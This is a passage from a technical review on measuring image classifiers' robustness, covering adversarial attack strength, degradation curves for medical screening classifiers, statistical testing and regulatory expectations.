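The geometric mean is the right summary because of a fact about logarithms. Let Z(t) be the average of L(δ)^t over random changes. The rate at which ln Z(t) rises with t equals the average of ln L(δ) among changes drawn at that t. Since ln Z(0) is zero, adding up these rates from 0 to q gives ln Z(q), and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the q-norm:

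ln ‖L‖_q = (1/q) ∫₀^q E_t[ln L(δ)] dt

Here E_t is the average over changes drawn at t, so the logarithm of the q-norm is the average log loss along the whole path.

Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful and gives a loss of 10, while all the others give 0.1. Harmful changes make up 0.1% of the draws at t = 0, 9% at t = 1, half at t = 1.5 and 91% at t = 2. If q is 10, about 15% of the draws along the path have a loss of 0.1 and the rest have a loss of 10. Their geometric mean is 0.1^0.15 × 10^0.85, or 5.0, which matches the exact formula. A random sample that missed the harmful changes would have given 0.1.

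### Models that change places

Rice and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They allowed every colour value to move by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on a 255-step scale. They trained one network normally, one on randomly changed images, and one adversarially, on images that a program alters to raise the network's loss. The last column gives the loss under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps towards higher loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set.

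| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 1 and a higher loss at q = 10. The network trained on random changes still has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 10, but a higher loss by q = 100. Measuring only the two extremes would reveal both reversals but not that they happen at different values of q. These figures are losses, not error rates, so part of the adversarially trained network's high starting loss may come from low confidence in correct answers.

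For the ordinary network, the estimated loss depends heavily on the sampling method. With 500 random changes per image, the estimate at q = 1,000 was 1.216, about a quarter of the path-sampling estimate.

Even q = 1,000 is a long way from the worst case, partly because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that a harmful change has a loss of 18 and must keep every value within a particular half of its allowed range. Such changes make up 2^(−3072) of the set, so at q = 1,000 they contribute only 18 × 2^(−3.072), or about 2.1. The sampler may also have missed some of the worst regions.

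The gap is smaller when there are fewer things to vary. Rice and colleagues also allowed small rotations, flips, crops and changes of scale, which take only a handful of numbers to describe. The ordinary network's loss was 4.889 at q = 1,000 and 5.625 in the worst case. That worst case is the highest loss the sampler found, so the true maximum could be higher.

### Accuracy by budget and by effort

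Most tests of adversarial inputs skip milder changes and report accuracy under attack at one perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) recommends two curves instead. One plots accuracy against the perturbation budget at a fixed level of attacker effort, and the other plots accuracy against effort at a fixed budget. Effort is measured as the number of search rounds or the number of times the attacker queries the model.

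The budget curve follows from the smallest harmful change to each image. Accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which that change is larger than ε:

accuracy(ε) = share of images with smallest harmful change > ε

A change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so true worst-case accuracy can never rise as the budget grows. This makes these failure points simpler than those for snow or cartoon effects, where a classifier can recover at a higher level. It also helps the tester check the search, because if measured accuracy rises with the budget, the search must have missed changes that cause errors.

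Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models and found that budget curves can cross. They compared two forms of adversarial training, TRADES and PGD-AT, on CIFAR-10, and TRADES gave higher accuracy at a budget of 0.05 but lower accuracy at 0.15. The larger budget allows changes of about 38 brightness steps, which people can easily see, so a tester would also need to check that the labels were still correct.

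The effort curve distinguishes between models that have the same worst case. If one model's accuracy reaches zero after 10 rounds of search and another's after 100, both can be beaten, but the second takes more work to beat. This matters most when the attacker has limited access. One model that adds random noise to its own calculations had 23.5% accuracy against an attacker who could see inside it, and 79.7% against one who could only send images and read the scores, up to 20,000 times. Dong and colleagues think the randomness made the second attacker's estimates of the gradient useless. A different attack with the same limited access brought accuracy down to 48.6%.

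Comparing a one-step attack with a multi-step one at the same budget, 8 brightness steps, shows why effort belongs in any report of robustness.

| Defence | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, many steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Compressing the image as a JPEG first | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 56.0% | 48.3% |

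The last two defences are equally accurate against the weak one-step attack, but one loses most of its accuracy against the stronger attack. The one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction the gradient gives. If the loss surface curves along the way, that direction stops being useful, and the attack can miss a harmful change that several smaller steps would find.

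### Searches that are too weak

A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy, and the model looks more robust than it is when the search misses harmful changes. Some defences cause these misses through gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as concealing the gradients without fixing the underlying weakness.

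Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to test the attack itself. For each image, they make some copies with small changes and others with changes that use the full budget. They then replace the network's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two groups apart, leaving the rest of the network as it was. The new network gives the original image one answer and the full-budget copies the other, so harmful changes exist within the budget. The tester then runs the attack on this network. An attack fails the test if it finds a harmful change for fewer than 95% of images. The tester also tries random changes, to check that the test isn't so easy that any attack would pass.

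The original attack failed on 11 of 13 published defences. One attack found a planted weakness for only 4% of images because a coding error let parts of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every image in the test. The corrected attack also lowered the actual defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

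A flawed evaluation can still pass the test. One attack passed even though it pushed images away from the network's own answer instead of the correct one, and so sometimes corrected the network's existing mistakes. The planted test couldn't detect this flaw because the modified network starts with every answer right.

Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD, Square Attack, and a search for the smallest harmful change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that AutoAttack's creators ran it on 49 published defences and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

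Shortcuts still occur, though some do little harm. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time. Its accuracies were about half a point higher than those on the public leaderboard. That small difference is reassuring for the kinds of model it tested, but a shorter search could inflate the measured accuracy of a defence that hides its gradients by much more.

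Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack measures accuracy at only one budget and doesn't show how close it came to the worst case. They run a pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools the model, keep the smallest one found for each image, and use these to plot accuracy at every budget. They also choose smaller sets of attacks that come close to the full pool's curve within a fixed limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model per image.

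They tested the sets on 13 models that had not been used to choose them. With the most computation allowed, the chosen attacks came at least as close to the full pool's curve as AutoAttack did on 10 of the 13 models when the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, and on 12 when it was on the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares). The full pool's curve shows the best result from the attacks in the pool, and a new attack could still do better.

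The choice of budget also affected the rankings, more for some kinds of change than for others. When the budget limited the overall size of the change, using a different budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. When it limited the change to each pixel, the team observed only one pair of models whose curves crossed at budgets above the standard one.

### Attacks on medical classifiers

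Medical studies have often used weaker searches than these. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy at budgets from 0.01 to 10, presumably in steps on the 255-step brightness scale. They used chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans, and trained each of five networks ten times on different splits of the data. The results below are for pneumonia on chest X-rays at a budget of 1.

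| Network | Unaltered | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT, the simplest | 96.4% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 24.6% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

All three networks do about equally well on unaltered X-rays, yet their accuracies under attack span nearly 90 points. The team chose this budget because it gave the widest gap, so the difference is smaller at other budgets. For skin photographs, the widest gap came at a budget of only 0.1, where the multi-step attack left the simplest network with 92.6% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 43.6%. How severe a given budget is can therefore depend on the kind of medical image.

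Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest model that performs adequately. The evidence is suggestive but depends on a 20-step search. The simplest network's accuracy hardly changed between the one-step and multi-step attacks, which could mean that the network is robust or that its gradients gave the search little useful information. A planted-weakness test would help to distinguish these explanations. On the retinal scans, which have four classes, the attack targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. This is harder than causing a misclassification into any wrong class, so the reported accuracies there are probably too high.

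The advice also doesn't hold consistently for adversarially trained models. On chest X-rays at a budget of 10, ResNet-8 reached 82.1% and ResNet-50 reached 61.1%. On retinal scans at a budget of 4, ResNet-50 did better, with 68.0% against 47.3% for ResNet-8.

Ghamizi and colleagues found that conclusions about chest X-ray models depend heavily on the data and the measure. Their networks had the same design but were trained on different datasets, and each scored 18 findings. The team measured how often a network's top finding was still right after an attack limited to 1 brightness step, and what share of its top three findings were still right.

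| Training collection | Top finding right | Top three right |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |

The NIH network is the most robust by the first measure, and the PadChest network by the second. The NIH network's score also varied with the test images, from 3.3% on PadChest images to 13.8% on NIH images and 34.4% on CheXpert images.

These attacks appear to have fallen well short of the worst case. Accuracy for the top finding rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew, but true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with a larger budget. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to explore the larger set of changes. When they instead steered the attack towards findings that rarely occur with the network's top one, the NIH network's accuracy for the top finding fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. If the budget was the same, the original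 search had missed many harmful changes.

Some of the low scores may have little to do with the attack. When the team altered images to fool one of the other networks, the NIH network's top finding was right about 15.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 13.8% under a direct attack. The CheXpert network did slightly worse on images altered to fool the others than on images altered to fool it. Attacks may transfer almost perfectly between these networks, or naming the single top finding may be difficult even on unaltered images, which can show several diseases at once. Including accuracy on unaltered images in the same table would show which explanation is right.

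### Searching over imaging faults

The same distinction between budget and effort applies to more realistic changes. Chen and colleagues, whose program searches for harmful combinations of scanner, display and export faults, varied both. They set the budget by requiring a similarity score of at least 0.9 or at least 0.8 between the altered image and the original. For effort, they compared a random search of settings with a Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. The accuracies below are for one model, Rad-CLIP, which scored 93.0% on unaltered brain MRI scans.

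| Search | Similarity at least 0.9 | Similarity at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Bayesian | 71.5% | 50.5% |

Loosening the similarity limit lowered this model's accuracy by about 20 points, and using the better search lowered it by about 5. Across all four models, three kinds of scan and two limits, the Bayesian search gave lower accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. The search method mattered much less here than for pixel attacks, perhaps because the faults have only a few settings to adjust.

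Even in the row for random settings, the program tries many settings for each image and keeps the most harmful one, so 76.0% isn't an average over random faults. To know how often ordinary faults would cause errors, a hospital would need the accuracy for a single random draw.

### The share of random changes a model survives

That figure is what probabilistic robustness measures. It is the chance that a classifier gives the correct answer after one random change:

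PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

Here f is the classifier and y is the correct label. One minus the formula's value, averaged over images, is the q-norm of the error at q = 1. The tester has to state how the change δ is drawn, whereas a worst-case test needs only the limits of the allowed set.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that probabilistic robustness suits medicine better than worst-case robustness. Poor focus and failing equipment affect images without anyone searching for the most harmful change, and a hospital can manage the resulting risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, add that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to training, by requiring robustness to most changes but not all.

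Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 was right on 90.68% of unaltered images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under poor focus and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 had higher accuracy on unaltered images and higher robustness under poor focus (72.32%), but its robustness under motion blur was almost the same (40.74%).

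These results are a useful warning about motion blur, whereas a worst-case test might have put both networks near zero for every kind of change. But each figure depends on how strong the tester made the changes and how often each strength occurred. A hospital whose microscopes rarely blur images that badly would see much better results than 40%. The figures also include images that the networks got wrong before any change.

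### What an average can hide

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that a good average can hide rare failures. Like an overall error rate, it can hide poor results on one kind of case, such as cancers that show only as microcalcifications, unless the tester reports each kind separately. Rice and colleagues point out that it can also hide a small region of the allowed changes where the loss is high.

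Ruling out rare failures on a single image takes many random changes. If a classifier makes no errors on n random changes to an image, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that image is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 changes.

An average also says little about an opponent who can try more than once. If a classifier fails on a share p of random changes, the chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds is

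1 − (1 − p)^n

| Random changes survived | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The column for one try applies to a scanner fault, which happens once and independently of the classifier. The column for ten applies to a dentist who photographs a tooth ten times and can see which image the insurer's software will accept. The number of tries is easier to interpret than q, and an insurer can estimate it from how claims work. But the table covers only opponents who guess. Someone with access to the gradient may need just a few steps to find a change that millions of random tries would miss.

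## Reading the curve for a screening decision

A screening programme considering a classifier needs to know how many cancers it will find and how many healthy women it will recall. A degradation curve can help estimate both numbers if the tester plots the right measure and relates the severity scale to the images the programme receives.

### Threshold drift in 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 have cancer. A classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 at its operating threshold. It finds 45 cancers and raises about 498 false alarms, so its PPV is 8.3%.

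Then an update to the scanner's software raises every score by the same amount, so sensitivity rises to 0.95 and specificity falls to 0.90. The classifier finds two or three more cancers, but false alarms double to 995 and the PPV drops to 4.6%.

The AUC stays the same, which is easiest to see in the equal-variance normal model. In this model, the scores of healthy women form a bell curve, and the scores of women with cancer form another of the same width, centred further up. If d is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, then

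d = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is its inverse. Before the update, d is 1.28 + 1.64, which comes to 2.93 when the terms aren't rounded first, and the AUC is 0.981. After the update, the two terms are swapped, so d and the AUC are unchanged. All of this damage comes from a rise of just 0.36 standard deviations in the scores.

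| | Before | Scores drift up | Scores drift down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| False alarms | 498 | 995 | 222 |
| PPV | 8.3% | 4.6% | 15.6% |
| AUC | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The last column shows an equal drift in the other direction. The PPV nearly doubles, but the classifier misses four more cancers. A curve of PPV alone would be as misleading as a curve of AUC, so the graph should show both sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold.

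The programme has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer. If the limit is 100, the upward drift is a bad trade, because it adds about 199 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Decision curve analysis turns this limit into a score by subtracting a hundredth of a cancer for each false alarm from the number of cancers found. Both drifts do harm, lowering the score from 40.0 to 37.6 for the upward drift and 38.8 for the downward one.

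A threshold can also suit one purpose and not another. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a model with an AUC of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.679. Its developers chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the training data, and F1 weights missed cancers and false alarms equally, which few screening programmes would do. Even within breast care, screening and the later assessment of recalled women need different thresholds, as *RAISE* (2023) points out.

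### Loss that a new threshold can recover

The programme can get its original results back by moving the threshold if all the scores have shifted by the same amount, but not if the scores of sick and healthy women have moved closer together. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.80 while specificity stays at 0.95. The AUC is then 0.961, only 0.02 lower, but no threshold restores both the original sensitivity and the original specificity. To find 45 cancers again, the programme would have to accept about 1,135 false alarms.

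A tester can separate these two kinds of loss by drawing two sensitivity curves. One keeps the original threshold, and the other resets it at each severity so that specificity stays at 0.95. If only the first curve changes, the problem is calibration. If the second falls too, the classifier is losing its ability to tell the groups apart.

The second curve applies only if somebody notices the drift and resets the threshold. *RAISE* recommends tracking sensitivity and specificity over time and reviewing the threshold with medical leaders, and notes that regulations in some places rule out fully automatic adjustment. Until a review happens, patients get the results shown on the first curve.

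### What summary measures hide

Choosing between two classifiers is harder when their curves cross. In the invented example below, both have a specificity of 0.95 at every severity, and the table shows their sensitivity.

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Classifier D | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

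C is better up to severity 3 and D is better beyond it, so a tester who reports a single number can make either look better by choosing which severities it covers.

| Summary | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at severity 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | C |
| Sensitivity at severity 4 | 0.76 | 0.82 | D |
| Average height of the curve, severities 0 to 5 | 0.836 | 0.839 | D, barely |
| Average height of the curve, severities 0 to 4 | 0.873 | 0.848 | C |
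| Rise in miss rate, average of severities 1 to 5 | 11.4 points | 2.8 points | D |
| Last severity with sensitivity of at least 0.85 | 3 | 2 | C |
| Last severity with sensitivity of at least 0.80 | 3 | 4 | D |

Performance at one stated severity is the easiest summary to understand, and the right one if the programme knows what its images will be like. But it doesn't show whether performance drops sharply at the next severity level.

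The average height is the area under the degradation curve divided by the range of severities. It averages away the differences between levels, and it also depends on where the tester ended the curve. For example, dropping severity 5 puts C ahead by 2.5 points.

The severity at which performance falls below a minimum is useful for deciding when to stop using a classifier. It doesn't show how far performance falls after that, and the best-ranked classifier can change with the minimum, as it does here between 0.85 and 0.80. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests programs that answer questions about pictures, also records the first drop and the range of errors so that it doesn't rely on one number.

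Relative corruption error causes the most confusion, because researchers use similar names for three different calculations. In the original ImageNet-C work, it is a network's rise in error divided by AlexNet's rise, the same calculation as the relative drop in MedMNIST-C. Zhang and colleagues' tissue-image benchmark divides a network's average error on altered images by its own error on unaltered ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) subtracts the error on unaltered images from the average error on altered ones, without a baseline network.

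All three measures can penalise a classifier for having a low initial error. If one classifier's error rises from 2% to 6% and another's from 20% to 30%, the first is better throughout, but its error has tripled while the second's has grown by only half. Subtraction ranks that pair correctly, but it would rank a classifier whose error rises from 20% to 22% above the first. This problem affected real networks in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, where ResNet scored as less robust than AlexNet on the relative measure despite being newer and more accurate.

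*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that some alterations are harder than others, and that dividing by a baseline network's error stops the hardest from dominating the average. This helps researchers compare designs, but a screening programme needs the number of missed cancers, which the division removes.

A curve of error rates also does not show whether the classifier becomes less confident as the images get worse. Knowing this would help a programme decide when to pass cases to a radiologist. Zhang and colleagues measure it by listing a network's confidence in order of increasing severity and counting how many swaps of neighbouring values are needed to sort the list from highest to lowest. For example, confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60 need one swap.

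### The worst subgroup

Every summary so far can hide a group of patients for whom the classifier works poorly. *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.970 for women under 50. Within that age group, the AUC was 0.984 for the least dense breasts and 0.951 for the densest. Dense tissue makes the task harder because it looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do.

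Reporting the worst subgroup at each severity reveals such gaps, but small groups produce extreme results by chance. Some of the smallest groups in the mammography study had a perfect AUC of 1.000, probably because they had too few cases. Chance also produces misleadingly low results. If a classifier's true sensitivity is 0.90 in each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 25 cancers, the lowest measured sensitivity will average about 0.78. The tester should name the important subgroups in advance and report the number of cancers in each.

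The worst subgroup can also change along the curve. The classifier might do worst on women with dense breasts when the images are ordinary, but on women whose only sign is microcalcifications after moderate blur. A line joining the lowest points would then mix results from different groups, so a separate curve for each group is clearer.

### Sampling error and paired tests

With 100 cancers in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 0.90 has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100), or 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 860 cancers, which would require mammograms from more than 170,000 women at the prevalence in the 10,000-woman example. Specificity is much easier to measure because nearly everyone is healthy. With 9,950 healthy women, its interval extends less than half a point either way.

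These intervals overstate the uncertainty about a fall in sensitivity between two severities, because only the women whose results changed contribute to that uncertainty. McNemar's test uses only those women. For example, if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.84 among 100 cancers, the test compares the number of cancers newly missed with the number newly detected, which differ by six.

| Cancers newly missed | Cancers newly found | Fall in sensitivity | p-value |
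|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 points | 0.11 |
| 13 | 7 | 6 points | 0.26 |

Sensitivity falls by the same amount in each row, but the evidence for a real decline is much stronger when every change goes in the same direction. A tester should therefore publish the two counts along with the sensitivities.

For a whole curve, the simplest method is the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of drawing new patients:

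1. Draw 100 women with cancer at random from the 100 in the test set, putting each back after drawing her, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the healthy women.
2. For every woman drawn, keep all her images at every severity.
3. Recompute the curve and any summary of it.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

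The bootstrap must draw women rather than images. A mammogram usually has four views, and treating 400 views of 100 women as 400 separate cases could make the interval half as wide as it should be. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, gives the same warning in its draft guidance on devices that use AI and suggests the bootstrap as one remedy. If the tester runs classifiers C and D on the same women, the bootstrap can also show how often C beats D at each severity and how uncertain the point where their curves cross is.

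### Number of steps and limits fixed in advance

Adding steps to a curve shows more precisely where a change occurs, but it doesn't reduce sampling error, because every step uses the same women. C loses nine points between severities 3 and 4, so an extra step there would be useful, while one between 0 and 1 would add almost no information. A sensible plan is to explore the curve on one group of patients, place the steps where it bends, and then run the final test once on new patients.

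More steps also mean more chances of a false finding. Five alterations at five severities in four subgroups make 100 comparisons. If none of the alterations had any effect, about five comparisons would still reach p < 0.05. The tester could require a much smaller p-value for each comparison, but that is too strict when the comparisons share patients, and it would miss many real declines.

When the programme wants to know how far along the curve a classifier remains acceptable, it is better for the tester to fix a minimum sensitivity, say 0.80, and check the severities in order. A severity passes if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above the minimum. Because the tester stops at the first failure, the intervals need no correction for the number of steps.

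With 100 cancers, C's lower limits are 0.85, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.77 at severities 0 to 3, so it passes up to severity 2. D fails even on ordinary images, where its measured sensitivity is 0.86 but its lower limit is 0.78. With 400 cancers and the same measured sensitivities, both classifiers would pass up to severity 3. The smaller test therefore had too few cancers to support a claim about D, and its result doesn't show that D is unsafe.

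The developer has to set the minimum before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer who sees C's curve could choose 0.85 and one who sees D's could choose 0.80, and both would report success. In its draft, the FDA asks for success criteria that the manufacturer has fixed in advance and justified clinically, and for a plan to deal with multiple comparisons. It also generally considers an estimate that doesn't account for sampling error unacceptable as the main analysis.

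### Tying severity to real images

A pass up to severity 2 has no practical meaning until someone describes what severity 2 looks like in a clinic. Renaming severity 5 as severity 10 would change even the area under the curve, though the images would be the same.

One remedy is to measure a physical property, such as blur in millimetres or noise in a uniform part of the image. The tester should measure it after altering the image, because the original already has some blur. If the original and added blur both follow a bell curve, the combined width is the square root of the sum of their squared widths. Adding 0.10 mm of blur to an image that already has 0.10 mm gives about 0.14 mm, and the same addition has a much smaller effect on an image that was already much blurrier.

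Visibility to people can also anchor a severity scale. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) measures how much a classifier's error rises under random changes too small for people to see, and treats resistance to them as a minimum requirement. Such changes are a reasonable first step on the scale, though resistance to them is little evidence of how a classifier will handle images with visible faults.

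For a screening decision, the most informative scale is how often each level of blur occurs. The programme measures blur on all of last year's mammograms and places the severities at, for example, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The last step is then the blur level that only 1% of those images exceed. If the horizontal axis shows every percentile, from the sharpest real image to the most blurred, the area under the curve gives its average height. This is the sensitivity the programme can expect, provided blur is the only thing that differs.

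### Weighting by frequency

The same expectation can come from a few levels:

expected sensitivity = Σₖ (share of images at level k) × (sensitivity at level k)

This is the sum that recovered ordinary accuracy from levels of difficulty, with image quality in place of difficulty. Suppose that 90% of images are good, 8% are mildly blurred and 2% are badly blurred, and that the classifier's sensitivities on them are 0.90, 0.84 and 0.60. The expected sensitivity is

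0.90 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.889

An unweighted average of the three sensitivities would be 0.78, which is far too pessimistic for this programme.

The programme can find the shares from recent images without diagnoses. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2023) describes an existing method, Mandoline, that works this way. It groups labelled test cases by characteristics that may shift, then reweights the groups to match unlabelled data from the new setting.

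As with levels of difficulty, the cases within each level have to be typical of the new setting. Strictly, the shares used to calculate sensitivity should also come from women with cancer. Using everyone's images is fine if blur is equally common in women with and without cancer, but not if, for example, a large tumour makes it painful to keep still.

Rare levels need special care because classifiers tend to be weakest where they had little training data. Bayram and Ahmed trained several kinds of classifier on 20,000 artificial points, tested them on shifted points, and found that the models were strongly biased towards regions where training points were dense. The decline depended greatly on the task. With two input variables, the accuracy and F1 score of the most robust method fell by about 2% at most, while with four variables most declines exceeded 25%.

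Failure at rare levels also barely changes a weighted sum. If the classifier missed every cancer in the badly blurred images, the expected sensitivity would fall only from 0.889 to 0.877. A programme should therefore set a separate minimum sensitivity for the worst blur level it intends to accept, and retake images blurred beyond that level.

How often each severity occurs can settle the choice between C and D. If every image is either ordinary or at severity 5, C has the higher expected sensitivity unless more than about 26% of images are at severity 5. Most programmes would choose C, but a mobile unit with an old scanner might choose D. A programme could also use C and spend money on better images.

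### What regulators ask for

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk warrants. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to test scanner changes and blur before optimised pixel noise, and to justify the highest severity they test by what could happen in a clinic. The FDA also asks for results at each operating threshold and, generally, for separate results by site, patient group and imaging equipment. It asks that any comparison with a clinician or another device use the same patients, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison.

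Some devices include a quality check that rejects poor images before they reach the classifier. This can hide degradation, because the rejected images may be the hard ones. Suppose the check rejects 30 of 100 cancers at severity 4, and the classifier finds 63 of the remaining 70. Its sensitivity appears to be 0.90, as good as on ordinary images. The FDA suggests reporting the share of rejected images and repeating the analysis as if the classifier had got them all wrong, which here gives a sensitivity of 0.63. A programme that retakes rejected images would do better, but it would have to call the women back.

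The guidance consists of recommendations and isn't yet final. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027.

European law is more binding but less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page on the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their lives. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness, but the article itself sets no method, so a manufacturer still has to choose and defend a severity scale.

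*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also delays these duties until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where those laws already give equal protection, and to limit the AI Act's requirements there, possibly including Article 15. The medical device rules still govern clinical studies in any case. Mondaq's *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations* describes the AI Act's validation of accuracy and robustness as additional to that clinical evidence, so a good degradation curve would not replace a clinical study.

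## Whether stepwise tests predict results at real clinics

A degradation curve made from altered images is only useful to a clinic if it predicts results on images that nobody altered. To check it, a tester needs real images from the new setting, with diagnoses, and compares the predicted change in performance with the change that occurred. Such a comparison can support three claims:

- Direction: performance will fall, or rise.
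- Ranking: one model will hold up better than another.
- Size: sensitivity will fall by, say, 8 points.

A test can correctly predict which classifiers will lose the most accuracy and still be wrong about how much they will lose. Suppose a test predicts that three classifiers will lose 1, 2 and 3 points of accuracy at a new hospital, and they actually lose 6, 9 and 12. The direction and ranking are right, and the correlation between predicted and real losses is 1, but the predictions are too low by 7 points on average. A hospital could use this test to choose a classifier but not to estimate how many cancers the classifier would miss.

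### Counterfactual images and real scanners

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked all three claims on medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in PadChest X-rays from one scanner maker (Philips or IDC) and tested them on X-rays from the other. They also trained classifiers to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner in EMBED, an American collection, and tested them on mammograms from three others. For both tasks, they trained three designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a Vision Transformer) with three random seeds each.

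To predict the effect of a new scanner, the team made counterfactual images of the test patients. Their generator turns an image into hidden values, then rebuilds it from those values and the name of the scanner. Changing the name while keeping the values should change the image's appearance and leave the anatomy mostly unchanged. The team compared results on these images with results on real images from the new scanner. The real images came from different patients, whom the team matched on age and pneumonia for the X-rays and on breast density for the mammograms. The team also tried five simple alterations, such as extra contrast or blur.

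The table shows how well the predicted changes in performance matched the real ones. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of results that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order, so 0 is no better than chance.

| Shift | Right direction | Correlation | Kendall's tau | Correlation for the best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, new scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
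| X-rays, other sex | 83% | 0.85 | 0.70 | About 0.47 |
| X-rays, both at once | 100% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Mammograms, new scanner | 96% | 0.69 | 0.53 | Lower than 0.69 |

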